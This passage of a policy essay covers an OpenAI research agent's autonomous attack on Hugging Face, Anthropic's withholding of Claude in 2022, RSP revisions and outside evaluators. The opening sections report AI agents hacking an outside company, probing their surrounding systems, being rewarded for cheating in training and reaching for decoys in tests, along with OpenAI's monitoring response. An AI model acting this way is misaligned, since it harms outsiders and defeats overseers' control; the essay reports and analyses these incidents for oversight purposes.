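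The gap is harder to excuse because safety experts had argued in February that OpenAI was neglecting protections against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework required for internal use. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that were both dangerous in cybersecurity and able to work independently for long periods. After the attack, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan (2026) that the model involved clearly could work independently for long periods, and asked where the safeguards were.

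OpenAI's response was much broader than its response to the long-running model. It paused some training for two weeks and made monitoring mandatory whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. After the most serious alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) and other outlets that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically, though it had shown how urgent they were.

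OpenAI also turned the incident into a test, as it had done with its long-running model's failures. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed decoys in the surrounding systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56 percent of tests, while Astra, the company's next major model, never did. This is a large improvement on a known failure, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones. OpenAI warned that future incidents may not resemble this one.

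### Does the harm stay small?

OpenAI assumes that early mistakes will do little damage and that it can correct them, and the known failures of its long-running model fit that assumption. The attack on Hugging Face also did limited damage, but not because few people had the model. The research model harmed outsiders even though no member of the public had access to it.

The harm from misuse depends largely on who has the model, so withholding it is still useful. Keeping GPT-2's weights private in 2019, for example, prevented outsiders from using that copy of the model. But the harm from a misbehaving agent depends on what the agent can reach, and an agent kept private can still attack outsiders. Withholding therefore protects against misalignment only if the agent also runs in a secure sandbox and someone monitors it.

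This also weakens the case for private testing as a safe alternative to a limited release. In the invented example of a new system's release, a private test that caught 80 percent of dangers scored slightly higher than a trial with 5 percent of users (5 against 4.45), but only because the test was assumed to be harmless. If testing a dangerous system does as much damage as the trial, the private test's score falls to 4, making it the worse option. Better containment would make private testing the better option again.

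The incident supports one part of OpenAI's thinking, that if progress is continuous, milder failures should usually precede serious ones. Milder failures did appear about six weeks before the attack. But such failures make the next system safer only if somebody recognizes them and has the authority to stop the work, and OpenAI did not act on these in time. Training may also have made matters worse. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and some were rewarded for cheating.

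Future failures may also do more harm. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that equally misaligned but more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe. The discovery depended partly on luck, because the agents had attacked a company that could detect them and tell the public. Linch's *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* therefore calls for outside auditors to watch internal deployments and for mandatory logs of what untested models do. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major developers and also wants companies to log them and investigate the worst. Customers can report failures they encounter in a public model, but they may never hear of one inside a company unless the company chooses to disclose it.

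## Claude in 2022: held back before ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022 but did not launch it until March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4. By then OpenAI had already launched ChatGPT, on November 30, 2022. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it explained the same day why it was holding the model back. Anthropic did not explain its decision about Claude until it was starting to deploy it, so outsiders have to rely on accounts the company gave after the decision.

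### Four accounts of the decision

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (March 8, 2023) that it had trained Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of deploying it publicly. It was now deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This explanation appears in a passage about research that makes AI more capable. Anthropic said it generally did not publish such research because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it tried to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". The passage does not mention ChatGPT or lost revenue.

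According to the same statement, Anthropic believed it needed the largest models for its safety research, partly because some safety methods work only on them. But it also wanted to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. Training a frontier model and keeping it private seemed to satisfy both aims.

Amodei gave Perrigo a more dramatic account in 2024. In it, Anthropic finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, but Amodei was so worried about the consequences of releasing it that he chose to do more internal safety testing instead. He wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he said. "But it's not totally clear-cut."

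In early 2025, an interviewer asked Amodei for examples that would answer a cynic who thought Anthropic's mission was marketing. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he replied that the company had delayed Claude by about six months because it was unsure whether the model was safe and whether it wanted to start a race. He said the delay had "real commercial consequences" but had set the company's culture.

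Amodei was firmest in a February 2026 conversation with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath (The Singju Post, 2026). When Kamath told him that people distrust executives who claim to be doing good, Amodei answered that people should judge Anthropic by its actions. His first example was the decision to hold back Claude. He said Anthropic had feared an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely, so it waited to release Claude until another company had started one. He thought this probably gained the world a few months and probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

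| Date of the account | When Claude was ready | Reason for waiting | Cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Trained in spring 2022 | Safety research, and a large gap to public models | Not mentioned |
| 2024 | Finished in summer 2022 | Fear of starting a race, and more safety testing | Billions of dollars, in Perrigo's estimate |
| Early 2025 | Just before ChatGPT | Doubts about safety, and reluctance to start a race | "Real commercial consequences" |
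| February 2026 | Before ChatGPT | Fear of an arms race | Probably the lead in consumer AI |

The dates can be reconciled because companies train chatbots in stages. Anthropic could have had a first version in the spring and a finished product in the summer. A six-month delay fits if Amodei was counting from about September 2022 to the launch in March 2023. The delay was ten months or more if counted from the spring.

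The reasons are also compatible, but the emphasis changed. Anthropic's remark about the gap to public models makes little sense unless it already cared how Claude's release would affect other developers. But later accounts gave the race more prominence, and the cost of holding Claude back came up only after ChatGPT's success had shown how large it might be. The 2023 account is the closest to the events, so it deserves the most weight on what Anthropic was thinking. It also allows for a more practical explanation, that a company of about 50 people may not have been able to do its research and build a consumer product at the same time.

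None of the four accounts names anyone outside Anthropic who could use Claude in 2022. This omission matters because one criticism of the decision to withhold Claude depends on how much OpenAI knew.

### How OpenAI came to launch ChatGPT

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, an OpenAI project from December 2021 that searched the internet and wrote answers to questions. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), which draws on interviews with team members, reports that they put a similar conversational interface on GPT-3.5. OpenAI showed a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022, but it attracted almost no attention. About 50 friends and relatives of the team tried the prototype, and roughly one in ten used it every day.

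Some OpenAI staff wanted to wait because GPT-4, already in development, would make a better chatbot, and because other companies had embarrassed themselves by launching too early. Meta had just withdrawn Galactica, a system that produced false research. Two colleagues remember John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, casting the deciding vote. He and Altman favored an early release because they thought it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly.

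In mid-November, Schulman set the launch for November 30. Most of the system was ready, but the team had not yet tested it for vulnerabilities and spent much of the remaining time trying to make it misbehave. In a poll on the company's Slack, most employees guessed that ChatGPT would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users, but it had more than a million within five days.

An earlier Forbes report, quoted by Willison (2025), makes the decision sound less principled. That fall, Altman and his colleagues had shelved the chatbot to work on more specialized products. They changed their minds in November, after the alternatives failed to catch on inside the company and tools such as Stable Diffusion set off a boom. Greg Brockman told Forbes that nobody at OpenAI had been "that enamored" of the chatbot.

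Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, a November 2023 article in The Atlantic, that rumors of a coming chatbot from Anthropic had hastened ChatGPT's launch. According to Tech Policy Press, the article as a whole drew on interviews with ten current and former OpenAI employees, not all of whom necessarily spoke about this claim. The Verge also mentions a New York Times report that some of the team feared competitors would launch first. The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, published three years after the launch, says Altman wanted to beat competitors and to see how people would use the chatbot.

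These accounts can all be true, but they explain different things. Schulman and Altman's belief in early release explains why OpenAI was willing to launch an unpolished chatbot, but not why it shelved the chatbot in the fall and then rushed it out in November. The company had held that belief all year, so something else must have changed in those weeks. Possible causes include the failure of the other products and fear of a competitor.

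On October 1, 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board about a plan to publish a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. Internal Tech Emails reproduces the message, which became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against him. Altman wanted to act soon, "before Stability or someone else does," and thought that a release would discourage others from publishing similar models. The email does not confirm the rumor about Anthropic, because it concerned a different model and the only rival it named was Stability, the maker of Stable Diffusion. But it makes the rumor more believable, because it shows Altman proposing to release a model early to get ahead of a competitor.

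### Months gained and months lost

Amodei's claim that the world gained a few months depends on what would have happened if Anthropic had launched Claude as soon as it could. By Perrigo's account, Anthropic faced the decision about three months before ChatGPT appeared. If launching Claude would have set off the same frenzy as ChatGPT did, waiting delayed it by three months. If Anthropic could have launched the version it trained in the spring, the delay might have been twice as long. The three and a half months that Anthropic waited after ChatGPT's launch do not count toward the gain. Anthropic may have used them well, but the race had already begun, and keeping Claude private could no longer delay it.

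It is hard to say whether Claude would have had the same effect. OpenAI's customers could already use GPT-3.5, so ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free and easy to talk to, and another company could have offered that. But OpenAI's earlier demonstration had gone almost unnoticed, and Anthropic was small and little known. If the chance of a similar frenzy was 50%, the expected delay was about six weeks.

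Critics have argued that holding Claude back failed because rivals knew about it anyway. In an online discussion of Anthropic's 2023 statement, one reader gave a roughly 30 percent chance that OpenAI had built much of ChatGPT because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. The dates fit poorly with the strong version of this theory, in which Claude gave OpenAI the idea. WebGPT was older than Claude, and OpenAI was demonstrating its own chatbot in the same year. The weaker version, in which rumors affected only ChatGPT's timing, is consistent with Hao and Warzel's reporting.

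Another reader in the discussion replied that the rumors did not make withholding pointless. This reader ranked the options from best to worst for slowing AI down: building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors learn about, showing it off, and releasing it. Anthropic ended up somewhere in the middle. A third reader accepted the ranking but objected that avoiding the worst options does not make an action good.

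The disagreement is about which alternative to compare withholding with. If three other companies each have a 10 percent chance of launching a chatbot in any given month, the chance that none of them does is 0.9³, or about 73 percent, so the first launch comes after 3.7 months on average. If a fourth company then builds a chatbot and keeps it private, but rumors about it raise the others' monthly chance to 14 percent, the average wait falls to 2.7 months. Withholding the chatbot delays the first launch by an average of 2.7 months compared with launching it at once, but building it makes the first launch come about a month sooner than if the company had never built it.

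These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's alternatives give a rough limit on the real loss. If it had waited for GPT-4, as some staff wanted, its chatbot might have appeared in March 2023 instead of November 2022. So if the rumors were decisive, which nobody has shown, Claude's existence could have brought the race forward by about three and a half months, slightly more than the three months Anthropic gained by not launching in late summer. Even so, Amodei's claim addresses whether Anthropic was right to hold Claude back, but not whether it should have built Claude in the first place. Anthropic said it built Claude because safety research required a model of this size.

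The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. Anthropic used the time for safety research on Claude, but governments made little use of it because they did not yet know they should. Perrigo observes that ChatGPT alerted regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years, and within eight months Amodei was testifying about them in the Senate. If Anthropic delayed the race, it probably also delayed regulators' attention to these dangers.

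Amodei called the situation in 2022 a "one-time overhang", meaning that Anthropic and a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were while the public could not. OpenAI's argument that society needs time to adapt is a fair objection to long secrecy but a weak one to a three-month delay, especially since businesses could already build on GPT-3.5.

### The market Anthropic gave up

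The commercial loss is more plausible than the safety gain. The Verge reported in December 2024 that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users and was bringing in $4 billion. Anthropic might have won many of those users by launching first, and Amodei has said the company probably gave up the lead in consumer AI.

No one knows whether Anthropic would have won the consumer market had it released Claude before ChatGPT. Even with Microsoft's backing, OpenAI saw its servers crash within hours of the launch and kept running out of capacity as the service grew. Anthropic, a fraction of OpenAI's size, could have had the same trouble while a larger competitor copied the idea. Being first also affected the number of users more than the technology. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* noted that the lead among AI developers had changed hands many times by late 2025. In his conversation with Kamath, Amodei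 described Anthropic as a company that serves other companies, and its absence from the consumer market in 2022 did not prevent it from building that business.

Withholding Claude could have hurt safety as well as Anthropic's profits. A race to the top depends on the careful company's success, so Anthropic loses influence with each customer it leaves to a less careful rival.

### Google had a chatbot too

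Google had been holding back chatbots for longer than Anthropic. It withheld Meena in 2020, then announced a successor, LaMDA, in 2021 and kept that from general use too. According to TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a summary of an interview with Schulman, these systems were more specialized for chatting in character. People used them for fun, while OpenAI's models could help with practical work such as improving code. LaMDA therefore differed from ChatGPT, but it shows that Google had the people and technology to make something similar.

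Google changed course after ChatGPT succeeded, declaring a "code red" and creating a fast track through its safety and ethics reviews. In March 2023 it launched Bard, which at first ran on a version of LaMDA. The Week's *2023* notes that Google admitted it did not think Bard was ready for the public. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, called the competition a race to the bottom and worried that products were appearing before anyone fully understood how they behaved.

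The state of the field in the fall of 2022 is the best evidence that the race would have come anyway. By then, OpenAI had a chatbot and had finished training GPT-4, Google had LaMDA, and Stability AI had shown that a young company could release a powerful model without anyone's permission. Restraint could last only until one of these companies decided to release, and Anthropic controlled only its own decision. It could change the start of the race by weeks or months, which is all that Amodei claims.

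The comparison with Google also shows that withholding a model is weak evidence of motive. Google earned most of its money from search advertising, and a chatbot that made things up could have damaged that business. Caution and self-interest both favored keeping LaMDA private, so hardly anyone describes Google's decision as a sacrifice. Anthropic had no such business to protect, which makes its decision better evidence of concern about safety. Yet both companies launched their chatbots in the same month, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

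Anthropic's policy of waiting until someone else released a chatbot resembles the strategy that can sustain restraint in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it deters rivals only if they know about it. A rival that expected Anthropic to wait might have felt less need to hurry. Anthropic did not announce its policy in 2022, however, and if Hao and Warzel are right, people at OpenAI heard that an Anthropic chatbot was coming and felt more need to hurry.

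### Was the delay a costly signal?

In October 2023, *Decoding Intentions* gave academic support to the idea that Anthropic had sent a message by holding Claude back. The paper, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Toner was also on OpenAI's board.

The paper asks how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable. Its answer is costly signals, and the authors distinguish four ways in which the sender can pay for them:

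- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, for example by building testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due in the future, as with continuing checks on how a data center uses its chips.
- Reducible costs are paid up front, but the sender can earn them back over time, as with investment in AI models that are easier to interpret.

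Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treated the delay of Claude as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up possible future revenue that it could not recover. They wrote that Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to spur, as quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. They thought the company was trying to promote responsible norms in the industry and did not plan to make up the lost revenue by gaining market share.

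They contrasted this with OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which they thought had largely failed as a signal of the company's commitment to safety, despite a welcome from researchers, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. They criticized the launch because competitors had responded by hurrying or bypassing their own safety reviews. They did not accuse OpenAI of wanting a race, and noted that it had intended ChatGPT as an inconspicuous research preview, built on a model already in wide use.

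The argument that Anthropic sent a signal by delaying Claude has a gap, because Anthropic did not tell the public about the decision in 2022, when disclosure might have influenced other companies. It disclosed the decision only as it was starting to sell Claude, and even then few people seem to have noticed. As late as February 2026, NDTV presented the decision as something Amodei had just revealed. The delay is better described as evidence for later observers than as a message Anthropic sent at the time.

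Perrigo estimates that the decision may have cost Anthropic billions of dollars, which could be far more than the company expected to lose. In 2022 OpenAI's employees, who knew ChatGPT better than anyone, expected it to attract a few tens of thousands of users. If Anthropic's forecast was similar, it thought it was giving up some publicity and a modest head start. Perrigo writes that Amodei knew a release could bring fame and fortune, which suggests a higher forecast, but Amodei was speaking after ChatGPT had brought OpenAI both. No internal Anthropic forecast from 2022 has become public.

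The cost of the delay may also have been more recoverable than Imbrie, Daniels and Toner supposed. The delay earned trust among people concerned with AI safety, and that trust can help a company recruit staff and win careful customers. If so, the delay belongs with the reducible costs, and a shrewd company with no special concern for safety might also have chosen it. But that choice would have required remarkable foresight in the summer of 2022, since almost nobody predicted how famous the missed opportunity would become.

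*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that published ethical principles can be worthless as a guide to how a company will behave, and that the best signals are ones a company cannot easily send unless they are true. A signal that could be faked can still be credible if it requires a sacrifice, provided that the sacrifice is not too heavy for honest companies. By this standard, delaying a product is a better signal than publishing a list of values. But the argument also relies on repeated dealings between the same parties, and withholding the first Claude was a single decision. Observers could learn much more from what Anthropic did when it next had a model well ahead of its competitors'.

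### Altman's objection

Altman was angry about the paper. Futurism, summarizing a New York Times report, describes an email in which he reprimanded Toner and said she had put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner reportedly told the board that she had been writing for academics and wished she had phrased parts of the paper better.

What followed is disputed. Fortune (2024) reported that Toner later said Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board. The Decoder, relying on The New Yorker, cites an unnamed source who similarly said that Altman falsely claimed some directors supported her removal. Altman reportedly conceded that he had been "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone. The board dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned within five days and Toner lost her seat. She has said that the directors had stopped believing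 him after years of similar episodes, so the paper was at most the last of several causes.

Altman reportedly objected that the paper could hurt OpenAI. A chief executive could reasonably complain about a director who publicly praises a competitor during an investigation, but the objection did not address the paper's comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic. Altman could have argued that ChatGPT ran on a model that customers had been using for months, that OpenAI did not expect a frenzy, or that Anthropic had sped up the race by building Claude. The last argument would have been the most awkward for the paper, because Imbrie, Daniels and Toner credited Anthropic for the months it waited but did not account for any effect of the rumors.

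### What Anthropic learned

The lesson Anthropic stated in 2023 was close to a rule that a developer could study a model privately while it was far ahead of what the public could use, and deploy it once others had nearly caught up. Some readers understood this as a general policy. One said an Anthropic employee had told them that the company wanted to stay near the front in capabilities, so that its research would be relevant, but not at the very front. This reader was puzzled that Anthropic was deploying Claude while it still seemed slightly ahead.

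Anthropic had not promised to follow such a rule, and did not follow it for long. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, which Perrigo describes as by some measures the most capable public model of its time. Some people in the AI safety community felt misled. Others replied that the supposed commitment rested on a few private conversations and one remark in the 2023 statement. Both sides had a point, because Anthropic was explaining a single decision in that remark, but the reason it gave would apply just as well to later models.

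By 2024, when he spoke to Perrigo, Amodei had concluded instead that the incentives had to change. On this view, because Anthropic acted alone in holding Claude back, its restraint hurt the company and a race began anyway. The remedy was to compete in a race to the top, which is very different from staying behind the public frontier.

In 2025 and 2026, Amodei used the episode mainly to answer people who doubted Anthropic's sincerity. He also described it as an exception, justified by an overhang that would occur only once. After ChatGPT, he saw no further reason to wait: "the arms race has kicked off, now we can release our model." This position is coherent, but it makes the decision a poor guide to what Anthropic would do later. In 2022 the company was deciding whether to start a race, but afterward it was already competing in one, with investors and paying customers, and holding back a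 model could no longer prevent it.

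## Anthropic's race to the top: the theory and the spread of its practices

After ChatGPT's launch, Anthropic came to justify building frontier models by its influence over competitors. Amodei explained this reasoning most fully in November 2026. He recalled wondering, years before he founded Anthropic, whether to work on AI. He decided that the risks depended heavily on how people built it, and that a careful company could reduce them across the industry. AI would then be less dangerous than if Anthropic did not exist.

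By that standard, the safety work Anthropic prompts its competitors to do has to outweigh any speed it adds to the race, and behaving better than they do is not enough on its own.

### How one company could pull up the others

The process starts when Anthropic develops a safety technique and publishes it so that other companies can use it. Companies can copy a published technique with little effort, but they need more encouragement to adopt a practice that takes time or money. Amodei thinks much of this encouragement comes from recruits. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. Whenever one of them accepts a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. After a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

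Customers and journalists sometimes add similar pressure. Anthropic also publishes detailed analyses of its models' risks, which should help the public oversee the industry. Amodei compares these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand and says people underestimate them because nobody directs them.

The story about recruits is plausible but hard to check, because Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that some candidates may cite a practice only to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. Competitors would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. That mistake might still do some good, but a company that adopted a practice because of it would have little reason to keep the practice after noticing the error.

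Amodei also admits "a real tension" in the plan, because the leading company can influence the others more, but by leading it speeds up the whole field. In a footnote he adds that a company can still influence the others from behind, but less powerfully.

### How large must the reward be?

To see what this pull has to achieve in the two-player game, suppose a company earns an extra reward, *s*, whenever it holds back. The reward stands for the recruits, customers and good publicity that careful behavior attracts.

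| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3 + *s*, 3 + *s* | *s*, 5 |
| **A releases** | 5, *s* | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 + *s* by holding back too and 5 by releasing, so holding back is better only if *s* is more than 2. If B releases, A gets *s* by holding back and 1 by releasing, so any reward above 1 is enough. Holding back is therefore each company's best choice, whatever the other does, only if *s* is more than 2.

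If the reward *s* is between 1 and 2, the stable result is one careful company and one careless one. At 1.5, for example, A does better by holding back when B releases (1.5 against 1) but by releasing when B holds back (5 against 4.5). Anthropic could therefore profit from its reputation for years without making any competitor more careful, so its commercial success is not in itself evidence for the theory.

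The table assumes that both companies can collect the reward at once, which is doubtful. An engineer who picks Anthropic because it is more careful than OpenAI loses that reason once the two are equally careful. It makes more sense to treat the reward as something one company takes from the other. Suppose a company that holds back alone wins recruits and customers worth *s* from the one that releases, and no recruits or customers move when the two behave alike. Releasing alone is now worth 5 − *s* and joint restraint is worth 3, so *s* must again exceed 2. But this version is easier to sustain, because nobody has to keep rewarding either company once both hold back.

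The figure of 2 is what a company gives up by not releasing when its rival holds back, and most safety practices require a much smaller sacrifice. Publishing a policy might mean giving up 0.1 on the same scale, so a very small reward would be enough to offset it. If Amodei's mechanism works, practices that require little sacrifice should spread quickly, while restraint that requires a large one should spread slowly or not at all.

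### Who pays, and for what?

Recruits provide part of a careful company's reward if they accept a worse offer to work there, and competitors are harmed when they lose those recruits. Customers are a less dependable source of reward, because a business that buys access to a model gets the full benefit of its abilities but only a tiny share of the benefit when a developer prevents a catastrophe.

Customers sometimes want the less safe option. Shaya Zarkesh, who led an infrastructure team at Anthropic before leaving in 2026, gives the example of zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI company does not store what its business customers send. Anthropic decided to drop it but later reversed that decision. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) counts the original decision among the safety policies that gave way to competitive pressure. Anthropic evidently saw a connection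 with safety, since it had completed an internal study that spring of how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

Recruits and customers also reward companies for looking careful. If a company can release and still collect half of the reward *s* this way, it gets 5 + *s*/2 when its rival holds back, and *s* must exceed 4 before restraint is the better choice. This threshold rises as caution becomes easier to fake.

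### The Responsible Scaling Policy and its imitators

Anthropic's best-known attempt to set an example was the RSP, which it first published on September 19, 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft of its weights. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into levels. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to say what safeguards models several generations away would need.

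In a February 2026 review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) counted its influence on others as a success. It wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the announcement. Some companies later built filters similar to Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union began to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that Anthropic got OpenAI and DeepMind to develop their frameworks, but he harshly criticizes what Anthropic did with its own.

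In 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. OpenAI gives some of the credit to its Preparedness Framework, which it calls "a leading model of how to address frontier risk", and does not mention Anthropic's RSP. Both companies could be right, because Anthropic may have influenced OpenAI, which then influenced the other signatories. But each company was assessing its own influence, and neither explained how it reached its conclusion.

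The order of events suggests imitation but does not prove it. OpenAI had called for public safety standards seven months before the RSP, so it might have written such a framework anyway. METR also offered sample wording for if-then commitments to any developer that wanted it, so similar policies could have come from a shared source.

Governments also helped spread these practices. A company that expected regulation had good reason to write its own rules first, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York have since made safety frameworks compulsory. Developers there must now publish one whether or not their recruits care about it. Anthropic had hoped from the beginning that its policy would inform legislation, so it can fairly cite these laws as support for the claim that a company can lead by example. But the laws do not show that competition for talent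 and customers is strong enough to sustain a practice.

Anthropic probably made these frameworks arrive sooner and look more alike. But other companies mainly adopted the easy part, publishing a document about risk. A company can adopt a framework and still interpret it narrowly when it becomes inconvenient, as OpenAI did when safety experts criticized its internal safeguards in February 2026.

### Anthropic loosens its own policy

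Anthropic had also been adjusting its commitments. In May 2025, the month it first activated its level 3 safeguards, it narrowed the accompanying security standard. Until then, the standard had excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under a state's control. Anthropic called this a minor revision.

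The February 2026 revision was much larger. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable and committed Anthropic to pausing development. The new one separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also adopted "competitor-contingent commitments", which apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Mowshowitz summarizes the policy as saying that Anthropic will no longer promise to hold back a potentially unsafe model if another company has released one first.

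Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Second, the US government had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which considers a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

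The last reason is a good one for not promising perfect security, but a weaker one for dropping the commitment to pause, since any company can stop developing a model without help. It would need help to make its competitors stop, though, and Anthropic evidently no longer wanted to commit itself to a pause that they might exploit.

Anthropic promised more openness in exchange. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, requires outside reviews of these reports in certain circumstances, and publicly grades itself on nonbinding safety goals. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit. That was never in doubt, and competitors and the public can rely on it much less than on a promise to pause.

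Anthropic found that it could put its level 3 safeguards in place on its own at reasonable cost, and some competitors built similar ones. But Anthropic did not find a way to make the costlier levels attractive to competitors or to itself.

Making commitments depend on competitors can also be a sensible strategy, since conditional restraint can sustain cooperation in a repeated game. But a company that waits for its competitors is no longer leading them, and the strategy fails if the company cannot see what they are doing.

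### Outside evaluators and the White House Accord

In September 2026 Amodei made a new unilateral commitment that addresses this second problem. Anthropic would let a team of outside evaluators work inside the company with the kind of access employees have. They would check whether it was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks, and called on governments to make other frontier companies do the same.

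Anthropic carried out the first part quickly. On October 15 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto what they published. The company was also talking to Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July, about becoming an evaluator.

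By then, a weaker version of the idea had reached Anthropic's competitors. On September 29, less than three weeks after Amodei's pledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the standards are voluntary and also cover preventing models from entering systems they should not. Amodei told reporters the pact was only "a start".

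Basu calls the pact deliberately light-touch, and says that its vague reference to future "laws or regulations" leaves room for stricter federal rules later.

Amodei presents the Accord as advocating steps similar to Anthropic's across the industry. Some evidence supports reading this as imitation. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's September essay, and the Accord followed it closely.

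But other companies had let evaluators in before the pledge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part, of the risks from AI agents working inside frontier developers. OpenAI had also given METR access to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and METR published its findings in August, before Amodei's essay. That attack and the smaller incidents at other companies gave every developer and the White House a reason to want outside checks. The US president was also asking the companies in person to sign, which is a very different kind of pressure from a job candidate explaining why they turned down an offer.

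The evidence that competitors imitated Anthropic is therefore weaker here than for the RSP. Anthropic may have helped to put outside evaluators on the agenda, but the summer's incidents and the government's involvement could have produced a similar pact without Anthropic. Anthropic pledged to give evaluators access like an employee's, while the companies that signed the Accord promised only to work with external auditors or evaluators. If a competitor went beyond the Accord and granted the same access, that would be much better evidence for Amodei's theory.

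### Can evaluators tell conduct from appearance?

Inside evaluators could strengthen the race to the top even if companies adopt the practice for other reasons. They can see whether a company does what it says. If they can reveal enough of what they see, recruits and customers could reward companies for being careful rather than for saying they are.

An early result was mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

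Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, since publishing its methods would speed up the race it says it wants to slow. But withholding them means that outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points, even though METR and Anthropic's own researchers were quite uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

Karpf doubts that such evaluators can restrain a company. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objects to Amodei's comparison with banking because bank supervisors are effective only when a government can impose serious penalties. METR cannot fine Anthropic or stop it from training a model. Karpf thinks Amodei is right about the dangers of a commercial race, but that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot align. He observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

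Amodei seems to agree with part of this. He wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, and Anthropic had already proposed compulsory independent evaluation in June. He would not need a law if the rewards of a good reputation were enough to make every company accept evaluators. Even without penalties, an evaluator can put pressure on a company by being able to publish a bad result. That threat is weaker than a regulator's, and it works only if somebody outside the company would act on the result.

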